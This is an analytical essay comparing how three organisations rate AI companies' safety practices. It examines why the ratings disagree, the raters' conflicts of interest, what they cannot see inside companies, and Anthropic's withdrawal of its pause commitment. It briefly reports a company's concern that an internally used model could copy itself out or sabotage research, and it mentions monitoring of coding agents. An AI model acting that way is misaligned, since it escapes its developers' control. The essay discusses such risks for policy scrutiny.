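With only five companies, even these fairly high correlations could be due to chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking. A random ranking would therefore do as well as SaferAI's about 12% of the time, and would reach at least 0.8 about 7% of the time.

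Much of the agreement also depends on including Anthropic. Without it, the correlations across the other four companies fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping two companies in one ranking can also change the correlations a great deal. If SaferAI had ranked Google DeepMind one place above Meta, both of its correlations would have been 0.9.

The choice of companies can also raise the correlation without any real improvement in agreement. The institute and AI Lab Watch both put DeepSeek last, and including it raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.89, but there was little doubt that a company with no safety framework would come last.

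The newest results agree somewhat better. In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute rated Meta well above xAI, as the other two raters already had. Its scores now have a correlation of 0.9 with both SaferAI's latest published scores and the last version of AI Lab Watch. But the ratings no longer cover the same period, since the other two describe companies as they were in 2025.

### Scope, measurement and weight

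Investors had the same problem earlier with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) divided the disagreement among ESG raters into three parts. *Scope divergence* arises when raters cover different subjects, for example if only one of them considers lobbying. *Measurement divergence* arises when they assess the same subject differently, for example if one judges a company's labour practices by staff turnover and another by how many workers have sued it. *Weight divergence* arises when they disagree about how much each subject should count.

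The researchers obtained the 2014 ratings of 924 companies from six agencies, along with the 709 indicators behind them. They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water and corruption, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Ratings calculated with these weights explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the agencies' actual ratings, which was accurate enough to identify the sources of the disagreement.

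Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone could look up, such as whether the same person is both chair and chief executive. Their scores on that question had a correlation of just 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with one agency tended to score badly with another.

Berg and colleagues also found that agencies that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This *rater effect* explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. An agency's general opinion of a company may influence how it scores each category.

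Correlations between pairs of overall ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For governance alone, the average was 0.30. Credit ratings, by contrast, have a correlation of about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, while ESG agencies each have to decide what good performance means. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) still describes ESG correlations as often below 0.60.

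Ratings of AI companies are more like ESG ratings in this respect, because there is no agreed definition of a safe developer. The comparable correlations, which use scores instead of ranks, are 0.80 between the institute and SaferAI, 0.92 between the institute and AI Lab Watch, and 0.65 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. The AI ratings seem to agree more closely than ESG ratings do, but five companies are too few to tell. If they were a random sample from a larger industry, a correlation of 0.80 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99.

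Five companies are also far too few for the statistical method that Berg and colleagues used, so nobody can give reliable percentages for the three sources in AI ratings. It is still possible to look at each dispute and see which source is responsible. The differences in scope are large:

| Subject | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety frameworks | One domain of six | The whole rating | No category of its own |
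| Tests for dangerous abilities that companies have run | Most of one domain | Not scored | Most of a category worth 27% |
| Safety research | Two of four indicators in one domain | Not scored | 14% |
| Harm from current products | One domain | Not scored | No category of its own |
| Protecting model weights | Not scored directly | Written commitments | 12%, for extreme security |

### Meta against Google DeepMind

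The ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind are the clearest example of how scope can change a result. Stelling and colleagues' later study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 16.4 percentage points ahead of Meta in July 2025, and its category scores show where the lead came from.

| Category | Points of Google DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 3.9 |
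| Planning | 1.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 1.3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 1.0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 0.6 |
| Misuse prevention | 0.5 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 70% of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch. SaferAI grades only frameworks, so it doesn't count completed tests or published research. Google DeepMind also led in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no choice of weights could have put Meta ahead there.

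The institute's grades are consistent with this. In Summer 2025, its reviewers gave Google DeepMind and Meta identical scores for Safety Frameworks, the one domain that covers the same subject as SaferAI's ratings, so Google DeepMind's lead in the overall grade came entirely from other domains. It scored 2.0 points higher than Meta for Information Sharing, 0.85 higher for Current Harms, 0.8 for Risk Assessment, 0.44 for Existential Safety and 0.15 for Governance and Accountability.

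Stelling and colleagues give much the same explanation. Meta's framework is more explicit about how the company models risks and monitors its systems after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. The other raters also look at research and system cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

Scope explains why Google DeepMind's large lead over Meta disappears in SaferAI's ratings. It doesn't explain why Meta ends up one point ahead, but the gap is so small that the two companies are best regarded as tied on paper. Google DeepMind would be ahead if SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25% to a little over 34% and split the rest equally among the other three components.

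The disagreement over OpenAI and Google DeepMind is similar. Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI on AI Lab Watch, mainly because of its safety research, planning and preparation for scheming. The institute's reviewers rated OpenAI higher, mostly for its governance, framework and performance on current harms, none of which has its own category on AI Lab Watch. But in Existential Safety, the domain closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns, the reviewers also put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, at 0.77 to OpenAI's 0.67.

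### The same criteria with different scorers

The institute's reviewers grade its Safety Frameworks domain using SaferAI's criteria, so the two ratings should differ little in scope, and any disagreement should come mainly from measurement or weight. They can be compared at two roughly matching dates. In June 2025, both raters considered the same versions of the frameworks. The institute's Winter 2025 grades and the scores in SaferAI's later study are a looser match, but both take account of the new frameworks that companies published in the second half of 2025.

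| Company | SaferAI, June 2025 | Institute's panel, Summer 2025 | SaferAI, later study | Institute's panel, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 2.15 | 34% | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 34% | 2.00 | 33% | 2.55 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 1.50 | 20% | 2.45 |
| Meta | 26% | 1.50 | 21% | 1.62 |
| xAI | 19% | 1.50 | 16% | 1.50 |

The rank correlation is about 0.9 in both comparisons, higher than the 0.7 between the two overall ratings. We would expect this if scope were an important source of disagreement.

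In Summer 2025, the main difference was that SaferAI separated the bottom three companies by seven points, while the panel gave all three the same score. The Future of Life Institute attributed such differences to the weights its reviewers applied. One reviewer said they had emphasised risk treatment and governance because understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it.

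SaferAI's component scores can be used to test this explanation. If treatment and governance each count for 40%, and risk identification and risk analysis for 10% each, Anthropic gets 41%, OpenAI 36%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all get between 20% and 21%. This reproduces the panel's three-way tie and the relative size of the gaps above it. The weights were chosen to fit, and the panel's scores are consistent with only two people having graded the domain, so the match could be partly luck. But the institute's explanation is at least plausible.

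Differences in weighting explain the Winter 2025 results much less well. The panel then scored Google DeepMind far above Meta and almost level with OpenAI, about nine tenths of the way from Meta's score to OpenAI's. In SaferAI's study, Google DeepMind trails OpenAI by at least seven points in every component, and no weighting of the four components would put it more than four tenths of the way from Meta to OpenAI. The panel's reviewers must have judged the frameworks differently than SaferAI did, or weighted the criteria within each component very differently.

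Comments from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI suggest that they judged Google DeepMind's framework differently. The Institute reported praise for its coverage of harmful manipulation and misaligned AI, and for its early-warning tests, which are meant to leave a margin of safety. SaferAI marked the same version down for wording that left more to the company's discretion. The framework now covered more risks but made weaker commitments on some of them. The raters focused on different parts of that change, and both reactions are reasonable.

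The panel's standards had probably also changed, because Anthropic's score rose by half a point while its framework was still Version 2.2. Two new reviewers had joined since the summer. Perhaps half of Google DeepMind's 0.95-point rise also reflects more lenient grading, although Meta and xAI benefited little from it.

The Summer 2025 results may also have been close because SaferAI's marks influenced the reviewers. The reviewers received SaferAI's mark for every criterion and could look up the quotations that supported it. People who start from someone else's numbers tend to stay near them. For Winter 2025, the institute said that it used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. The correlation between their scores and SaferAI's fell from 0.94 to 0.79. This drop would be expected if the earlier reviewers had relied on SaferAI's marks, but it doesn't prove that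 they did, because the comparison covers only five companies and the panel had changed.

Measurement divergence also appears when raters judge the same subject by different criteria. In Summer 2025, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind 3.0 for Information Sharing and xAI 2.3. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information on risks and xAI 28%. The institute's domain includes reports to the G7 and published descriptions of how models should behave, while Stein-Perlman looked for information about incidents, risks and capabilities.

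### How much the weights matter

The choice of weights matters surprisingly little for these five companies, though people who dislike a rating often attack its weights first because weights are clearly a matter of opinion.

If AI Lab Watch weighted its seven categories equally, its top three developers would stay in the same order and Meta and xAI would tie at 4.4%. Its rank correlation with the institute's ratings would rise from 0.8 to 0.87, and its correlation with SaferAI's would fall from 0.7 to 0.62.

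SaferAI's rating is a harder test because its weights are so uneven. The sheet from June 2025 lists 66 criteria, and the heaviest count about twelve times as much as the lightest. Giving every criterion the same weight produces these scores:

| Company | Published score | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 30.7% |
| Meta | 26% | 20.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 19.5% |
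| xAI | 19% | 19.5% |

The order stays the same, but Google DeepMind leads xAI by less than a tenth of a point. Meta's lead over xAI shrinks from seven points to one. Its published lead over both companies depended on a few heavily weighted criteria for modelling risks. Anthropic and OpenAI lead under either scheme.

The institute already gives each domain the same weight. If each of its 33 indicators counted equally instead, a domain with eight indicators would matter twice as much as one with four, but all five companies would still rank in the same order.

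The order of Meta and xAI on AI Lab Watch depended entirely on how the categories were weighted. xAI scored higher than Meta for openness on both AI Lab Watch and the institute's index. It had answered the institute's survey and published its system prompts, and Meta had done neither. Information Sharing was worth a sixth of the institute's total, while the closest category on AI Lab Watch was worth 8%. The larger weight helped xAI finish ahead of Meta in the institute's index.

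Berg and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with differences in weights contributing only 6% of the divergence. Companies that score well on one thing usually score well on others, so changing the weights tends to move every company's score in the same direction. Common weights would therefore do little to make the raters agree. They would have to settle what to look at and how to judge it, which is much harder.

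### The same leader at different levels

Rank correlations don't measure how well each company did. Anthropic came first with both a C+ from the institute and 34% in SaferAI's latest study, but those grades suggest very different levels of performance. The 2023 Cambridge review gave an F for anything below 50%, so SaferAI's top company would fail by a wide margin on that scale.

The ratings measure different things. SaferAI's 34% mostly describes how much of an ideal framework Anthropic has written down. AI Lab Watch's 27% is the weighted share of the actions on Stein-Perlman's list that Anthropic was taking. The institute grades safety frameworks on results. A C means that the framework prevents catastrophic risks "with a moderate degree of confidence", and an F means that confidence is very low or there is no framework.

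A reader could accept all three without contradiction and still believe that a framework with a third of the content SaferAI recommends gives very little protection. That reader would agree that Anthropic's framework was the best of the five but think the institute's C for it far too generous, a disagreement that a rank correlation would not show.

The raters also disagree about how far apart the companies are. Anthropic's score was about twice xAI's in both SaferAI's and the institute's ratings, but about nine times xAI's on AI Lab Watch. In a simple average of the three percentages, the rater with the widest spread would have the most influence on the companies' ranking.

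Statisticians usually make ratings comparable by rescaling each one to the same average and spread, as Berg and colleagues did. This works for comparing companies, but it removes any information about how high or low the scores were overall. Five reckless companies and five careful ones would look the same after rescaling if the gaps within each group were in proportion.

Each of the three raters found that even the best company falls well short of its standard. This means less than agreement on how the companies rank, because each rater chose a demanding standard. Still, three groups with different ideas of what companies should do all found large parts of it missing.

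### Complementary ratings and shared evidence

Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other, because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This seems right for Meta and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind can have done much more testing and research than Meta and still have made promises no firmer than Meta's. Someone choosing which company to trust would want to know both facts, and a combined score would hide them.

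Raters sometimes disagree even when they assess the same thing, so differences in what they assess can't explain every disagreement. Using the same criteria, SaferAI judged Google DeepMind's framework far weaker than OpenAI's, while the institute's panel judged the two nearly equal. Either at least one of them misjudged the frameworks, or the criteria are too vague to settle the question.

If the ratings measure different things, Anthropic's three first places are separate findings and can't be cited as confirming each other. They could still have a common cause, since a well-run company might do well at everything. But the rater effect, in which reviewers' general opinion of a company influences each grade they give it, would produce a similar pattern within a rating. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had the best score in all six domains in Winter 2025, and without the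 individual grades it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the rater effect.

Standardising the ratings would remove much of the disagreement but might not improve them. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also find that the scores contain real information despite the noise, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. AI raters are at an even earlier stage, so the case for letting them try different methods is probably stronger.

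Averaging several noisy ratings can be more accurate than relying on any one of them, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. If *k* equally reliable raters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their ratings reduces error as much as averaging those of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) fully independent raters. For example, if *r* were 0.5, three raters would be equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and if *r* were 1, they would be equivalent to only one.

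The AI ratings are clearly not independent of one another. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria, and it takes its evidence on published safety research partly from Stein-Perlman's tracker, adding newer papers and companies that he didn't cover. In Summer 2025, its Existential Safety scores put the five companies in the same order as his scores for boosting safety research, but the match is much less impressive because the reviewers were reading his list. The scores themselves still differed greatly, because the institute's domain also covers companies' plans for controlling very capable AI. Anthropic got 68% for research on AI Lab Watch and a D for Existential Safety from the institute's panel.

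However, this borrowing doesn't explain the agreement between the overall ratings. Without Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the institute's Summer 2025 scores for the other four domains average 3.18 for Anthropic, 2.48 for OpenAI, 2.08 for Google DeepMind, 1.41 for xAI and 1.13 for Meta. The order is the same as before, so the rank correlations stay at 0.7 with SaferAI and 0.8 with AI Lab Watch.

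The remaining overlap is harder to remove because all three raters rely mainly on what the companies publish. If a company wrote excellent documents and ignored them, all three could rate it too highly, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible.

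## What the raters can see, and how independent they are

The raters know that good documents can mislead them. The Future of Life Institute says that having to trust official reports is a significant limitation, given the stakes. Stelling and colleagues write that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company with strong but undocumented practices from one that makes good commitments and breaks them.

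### What happens inside a company

The institute's 2026 survey gives some idea of how much a rater takes on trust. The institute asked each company how far it had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, but neither named the missing parts, although the institute had asked for them. OpenAI said implementation was in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others, or it may just have answered more candidly.

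Another question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that it tested. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had changed the model afterwards and described every change in its documentation. Readers know that the summary model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention the changes only because Google DeepMind then said so. The company called the changes very minor and said it considered its fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro sufficient.

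The institute also seems to have mishandled some answers. It printed this reply about Gemini a second time in OpenAI's column, so OpenAI's answer is missing. Its grading sheet lists Google DeepMind's framework as still being implemented, which contradicts the survey.

Outsiders know very little about *internal deployment*, a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them. OpenAI wrote in the survey that this becomes a risk in itself once a model is good enough at hacking, because the model could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It also described a monitoring system that reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do. But only two of the five companies that returned the survey answered each of the three questions on internal use. The reviewers criticised OpenAI's answer about the timing of outside tests, and companies that skipped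 that question avoided the criticism, which gives them a reason to skip it again.

Even a careful company may say little about its security, to avoid helping attackers. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the hacking abilities of their models, which is almost no help in judging whether a thief could steal the weights.

The institute also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documented practices. Its grading sheets give examples of good evidence, such as an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but contain no such result for any of the nine companies. They rely on lawsuits, leaks and dismissals that reached the press, some of which have little to do with AI safety. One of the Google cases, for example, concerns a sales manager's behaviour towards clients. The institute treats a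 lack of leaks as a good sign because it suggests that the company deals with problems internally, but fear of managers can also keep employees from leaking.

Outsiders can sometimes see what a company decided, but not why. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI may have dropped the thresholds because its model had crossed them, or because it had decided that the tests were poor measures of danger. The framework doesn't show which, though minutes or internal messages might.

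### Should silence count against a company?

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. The effect of not answering is easiest to see in the scores for whistleblowing policies, where the institute's staff give no points if they have no information. Meta and Mistral both keep their policies private. Meta described its policy in the survey and scored 4.7 out of 10, with some of those points coming from a public policy on harassment. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it didn't answer the survey and scored 0.5. Mistral's policy could be better than Meta's, since outsiders can't see either one.

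Economists have a standard argument for treating silence as bad news. Suppose four companies know that their own quality is 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of ten, and can prove it at no cost. If they all stay silent, readers will assume each is average, at 5. The best company gains three points by disclosing, so it does, and the average of the rest falls to 4. The next company now gains two points by disclosing, and the process continues until only the worst company is silent, so a rater would be right to give a silent company a low mark.

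The argument fails if disclosure has large enough downsides. If they are equivalent to losing 2.5 points for each company, the best company still discloses, but the second-best doesn't, because it would gain only two points. The companies with 6, 4 and 2 then stay silent, and a rater who gives them all zero is wrong about each one.

Companies do have reasons not to answer the institute. It tells them not to share confidential information and publishes all the answers in full, so competitors and lawyers can read them. A company may also not want to lend credibility to an organisation that campaigns against its plans. But most of the questions are multiple choice, companies can skip any they like, and OpenAI and Google answered despite facing lawsuits over deaths. A rater who ignored a company's failure to answer would also reward companies for hiding their worst practices.

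It is probably best for raters to decide question by question how to score a company's silence. Describing a whistleblowing policy doesn't help attackers, so a company that says nothing about its policy deserves a low mark. Security details could help attackers, so silence about them is much less suspicious. In both cases, readers should be able to tell whether a company got a zero because the evidence was bad or because there was none.

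In the institute's December 2025 press release, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time", although only two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had not taken part before.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral should count in those companies' favour. A clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour when bad behaviour is more likely to become public. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a company punishes employees who complain. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to 29% if the press would report the punishment 60% of the time, but only to 47% if the press would report it 10% of the time.

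The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for the two Chinese companies, because China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. So the reviewers who found little to evaluate seem to have had the better argument. But that argument supports withholding a grade, not giving all three companies the F they received.

### Companies that answer to Chinese law

American companies often publish voluntary policies, while Chinese companies mostly respond to the state. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes them hard to compare fairly. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether a company is more likely to keep its own promise or to follow a government standard that has not yet come into force.

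Chinese rules can be strict. Companies must file information about their algorithms with the government, assess the security of their services before launch and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or revoke a licence. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules.

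A rater who looks only for published policies would miss all this. The institute includes the law in its grading sheets, but under incident reporting, the entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are identical. They describe a duty to remove unlawful content, retrain the model if necessary and report to the authorities, but not what any of the three has done, so reviewers can't use them to tell a diligent company from a negligent one.

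Some other indicators fit Chinese companies poorly. One is whether a company has reported on its practices through a G7 process, but according to the sheet, the three companies aren't based in a G7 country. Another is whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice.

However, the difference in legal systems is a weaker excuse than it might seem. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how companies should assess them. So a Chinese company can comply fully with the law without testing whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity", which seems fair for companies trying to build very powerful systems.

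Raters can overlook legal duties in the United States too. California's SB 53 requires developers to give an employee who reports a catastrophic risk monthly updates on the investigation. Anthropic's policy of telling employees within three months what it had done still got zero, because the institute was scoring only the policy. OpenAI made a similar point in its survey answers, writing that the law already treats dismissal and demotion as retaliation, whether or not a policy lists them. As more states regulate AI, raters will increasingly have to decide whether to credit a company for protections the law already guarantees.

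### Who funds the raters and who does the grading

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, the institute accepts no donations from big technology companies, governments or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which credit rating agencies have because they charge the borrowers they rate. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Most of its financial security comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Part of the gift serves as an endowment.

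Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions and has publicly distanced himself from its politics. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his concern that big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. The institute is evidently willing to disagree with its largest donor. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also funded the institute's first grant programme, but xAI still received an F.

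The institute's connection to Anthropic is more awkward. Jaan Tallinn, a director since the institute was founded and a past donor, also funded Anthropic, which the institute ranks first. On its finances page, the institute describes his donations and says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, but it doesn't mention his investment in Anthropic. There is no sign that he influenced the grades, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rank Anthropic first. He has also criticised the company, telling Semafor in 2023 that he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Still, the institute should disclose the investment next to the grades.

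The institute also chooses the reviewers, and says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, and the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) page lists a $250,000 grant to the group for general support. The grant gives her no stake in whether Meta or Mistral gets a better grade, but the institute should disclose that it has funded a group led by a reviewer described as independent.

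Shared opinions may limit the raters' independence more than money does. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel that included sceptics would probably give better grades for existential safety, or object to grading it at all. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety.

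Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic's Summer 2026 score would rise from 2.66 to an estimated 2.85–2.93, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to 2.40–2.48. Rounded down, these would be a B- and a C+. The order of the top four companies would stay the same, so the institute's worldview affects how low the scores are much more than which company ranks highest.

### When a rater is also a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute calls its index impartial and says it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. The two are compatible, since a rater can grade fairly and still want companies to improve. But the institute also campaigns for particular laws. When it released the December 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants and were still lobbying against binding standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's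 *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

The institute's campaigning and grading overlap most clearly in two of the ten Information Sharing indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The other is whether the company completed the institute's survey.

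If reviewers weighted all the indicators equally, moving from no credit to full credit for either endorsing the statement or answering the survey would add about 0.067 to a company's overall score. Endorsing the statement could then have raised Anthropic's score from 2.66 to 2.73 and its grade from a C+ to a B-. Answering the survey could have raised xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and its grade from an F to a D-.

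The reviewers seem to have given these indicators little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement. Alibaba did neither, yet both companies got a D for Information Sharing. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed the statement, but none of those companies' leaders did.

The survey indicator is defensible because answering is a form of disclosure. The indicator on the statement is much harder to defend. The institute argues that signing publicly commits a company to restraint, but a company could run excellent tests and still believe that a ban would be unenforceable or would hand the lead to someone less careful. Marking it down for that opinion makes the index less credible to the companies the institute is trying to influence. The institute could report who signed without including it in the grade.

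### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped G42 write the framework that it then ranked third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two one-sentence footnotes, which give no details of what SaferAI contributed or whether G42 paid for the help.

G42 may have scored well because it took advice from SaferAI, which knows what it thinks a good framework contains. But people also tend to be generous to their own work, and a rater who helped with a framework may give it credit for an idea that the text doesn't quite express. G42 scored 24% and Meta, in fourth place, scored 21%, so the two companies would be tied if SaferAI's score for G42 were three percentage points lower.

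The conflict also affects the peer ceiling, because G42 earned some of the best marks that make it up, including those for a management risk committee and external audit. SaferAI uses the ceiling to argue that companies are already willing to make stronger commitments, but it may have helped draft some of those commitments.

A sceptic can at least check G42's scores line by line against SaferAI's published reasons. Asking an outside researcher to score G42's framework would be a better check and would take little work.

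### What the companies say about their grades

The companies have mostly responded with general statements. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told reporters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately respond, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. OpenAI said it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards and continuously strengthens its protections, according to The American Bazaar. In these replies, no company identified a grade it thinks is wrong.

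Mistral made a more substantial objection in July 2026, after coming last. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argued that its customers can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also risky.

The objection is partly valid, because one indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and a company that has released its weights can do little about that. But the institute also counts open weights in a company's favour, because they give outside safety researchers deep access. Alibaba and Z.ai release weights too, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral could also publish a whistleblowing policy and the safety framework it promised in Seoul while still releasing weights.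 Mistral's concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but it doesn't explain most of the company's grade.

### What confidential access and inspection would add

Some outsiders already see more than the raters do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI says this access made the testing more rigorous and weaknesses easier to find. A rater who reads only the system card learns roughly what was concluded but can't judge how hard the testers tried.

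But this access depends on the company's consent. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards report about outside tests, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. METR published after such a review and said OpenAI's edits hadn't changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what its outside testers find. It pays them, but says payment never depends on the results. No company reported giving testers direct access to a model's weights or internal activity.

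An inspector with legal powers could choose what to examine. Suppose a company skipped a required safety test on 5% of its internal model versions. An inspector who picked 30 at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picked the 30, the inspector would probably find none.

| Question | What raters rely on now | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
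| Could someone steal the weights? | Published commitments | Access logs, results of simulated attacks |
| Did testing come before internal use? | The company's own answer, if it gives one | Dated records of tests and deployments |
| Can employees object safely? | Policies and press reports | Complaint files, confidential interviews |
| Why did the company release a model or drop a threshold? | Public explanations | Minutes, drafts and internal messages |

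Inspection would have its own weaknesses. An inspector could miss important conversations that employees never wrote down, and may lack the expertise to recognise a badly designed test. Much of the evidence would stay confidential, so the public would have to trust the inspector's verdict, whereas anyone can check SaferAI's marks against the text of a framework. An inspector could at least publish which records it asked for and which ones the company failed to produce.

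## Whether grades predict safer conduct, or change it

Until inspectors can check what happens inside AI companies, the best test of a rating is whether companies with higher grades go on to behave more safely. A rating's *predictive validity* is how well its scores forecast the conduct or outcomes they are supposed to indicate. AI raters know little about the predictive validity of their ratings. Stelling and colleagues, for example, leave it to future work to test whether companies that promise more also do more.

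### Three premises

Treating a high grade as a sign of safety requires three premises:

1. Good governance lowers the risk that a company's models will contribute to a catastrophe.
2. The rater's criteria capture good governance.
3. The scores capture how well each company meets the criteria.

The scores are the easiest to test, because a second team could grade the same evidence without seeing the first team's marks. The Winter 2025 panel came closest to such a test when it graded safety frameworks on SaferAI's criteria. The panel and SaferAI disagreed widely about Google DeepMind.

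An auditor with inside access could test the criteria by judging how well each company manages risk and comparing the results with the published scores. There is already some reason to doubt the criteria, because the Future of Life Institute reports that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fall short of their policies. A criterion that rewards only the policy would overrate all four.

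Testing whether good governance lowers risk requires outcomes, such as accidents, near misses or measurable weaknesses, from both well-run and badly run companies.

Even if all three premises are roughly true, the grades could still be a weak guide to safety. Suppose scores correlate at 0.7 with how well companies meet the criteria, which correlates at 0.7 with the quality of their governance, which correlates at 0.7 with safety. If nothing else connects scores to safety, their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The scores would then explain only about 12% of the variation in safety.

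### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In Winter 2025, Anthropic had the institute's highest score for safety frameworks. Less than three months later, it removed the commitment to pause that had been central to its framework.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain that the old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still commits unconditionally to its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends that companies across the industry protect their model weights from state-level attackers. It also no longer promises to explain how it has made the risks acceptable once a model can do the work of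 an entry-level AI researcher.

In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

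Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models weren't that capable. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, this is a problem for any rater that rewards strict thresholds, because they also give companies a reason to conclude that they haven't crossed them.

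Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. However, they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also note that Anthropic hasn't lowered its safeguards, and they welcome its new risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic largely judges its own progress, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how well the new policy works.

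The institute's reviewers were harsher, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers may have thought that the framework's added detail and outside review made up for the lost commitment. Anthropic's leading score in Winter 2025 did not indicate whether the company would keep its best-known promise.

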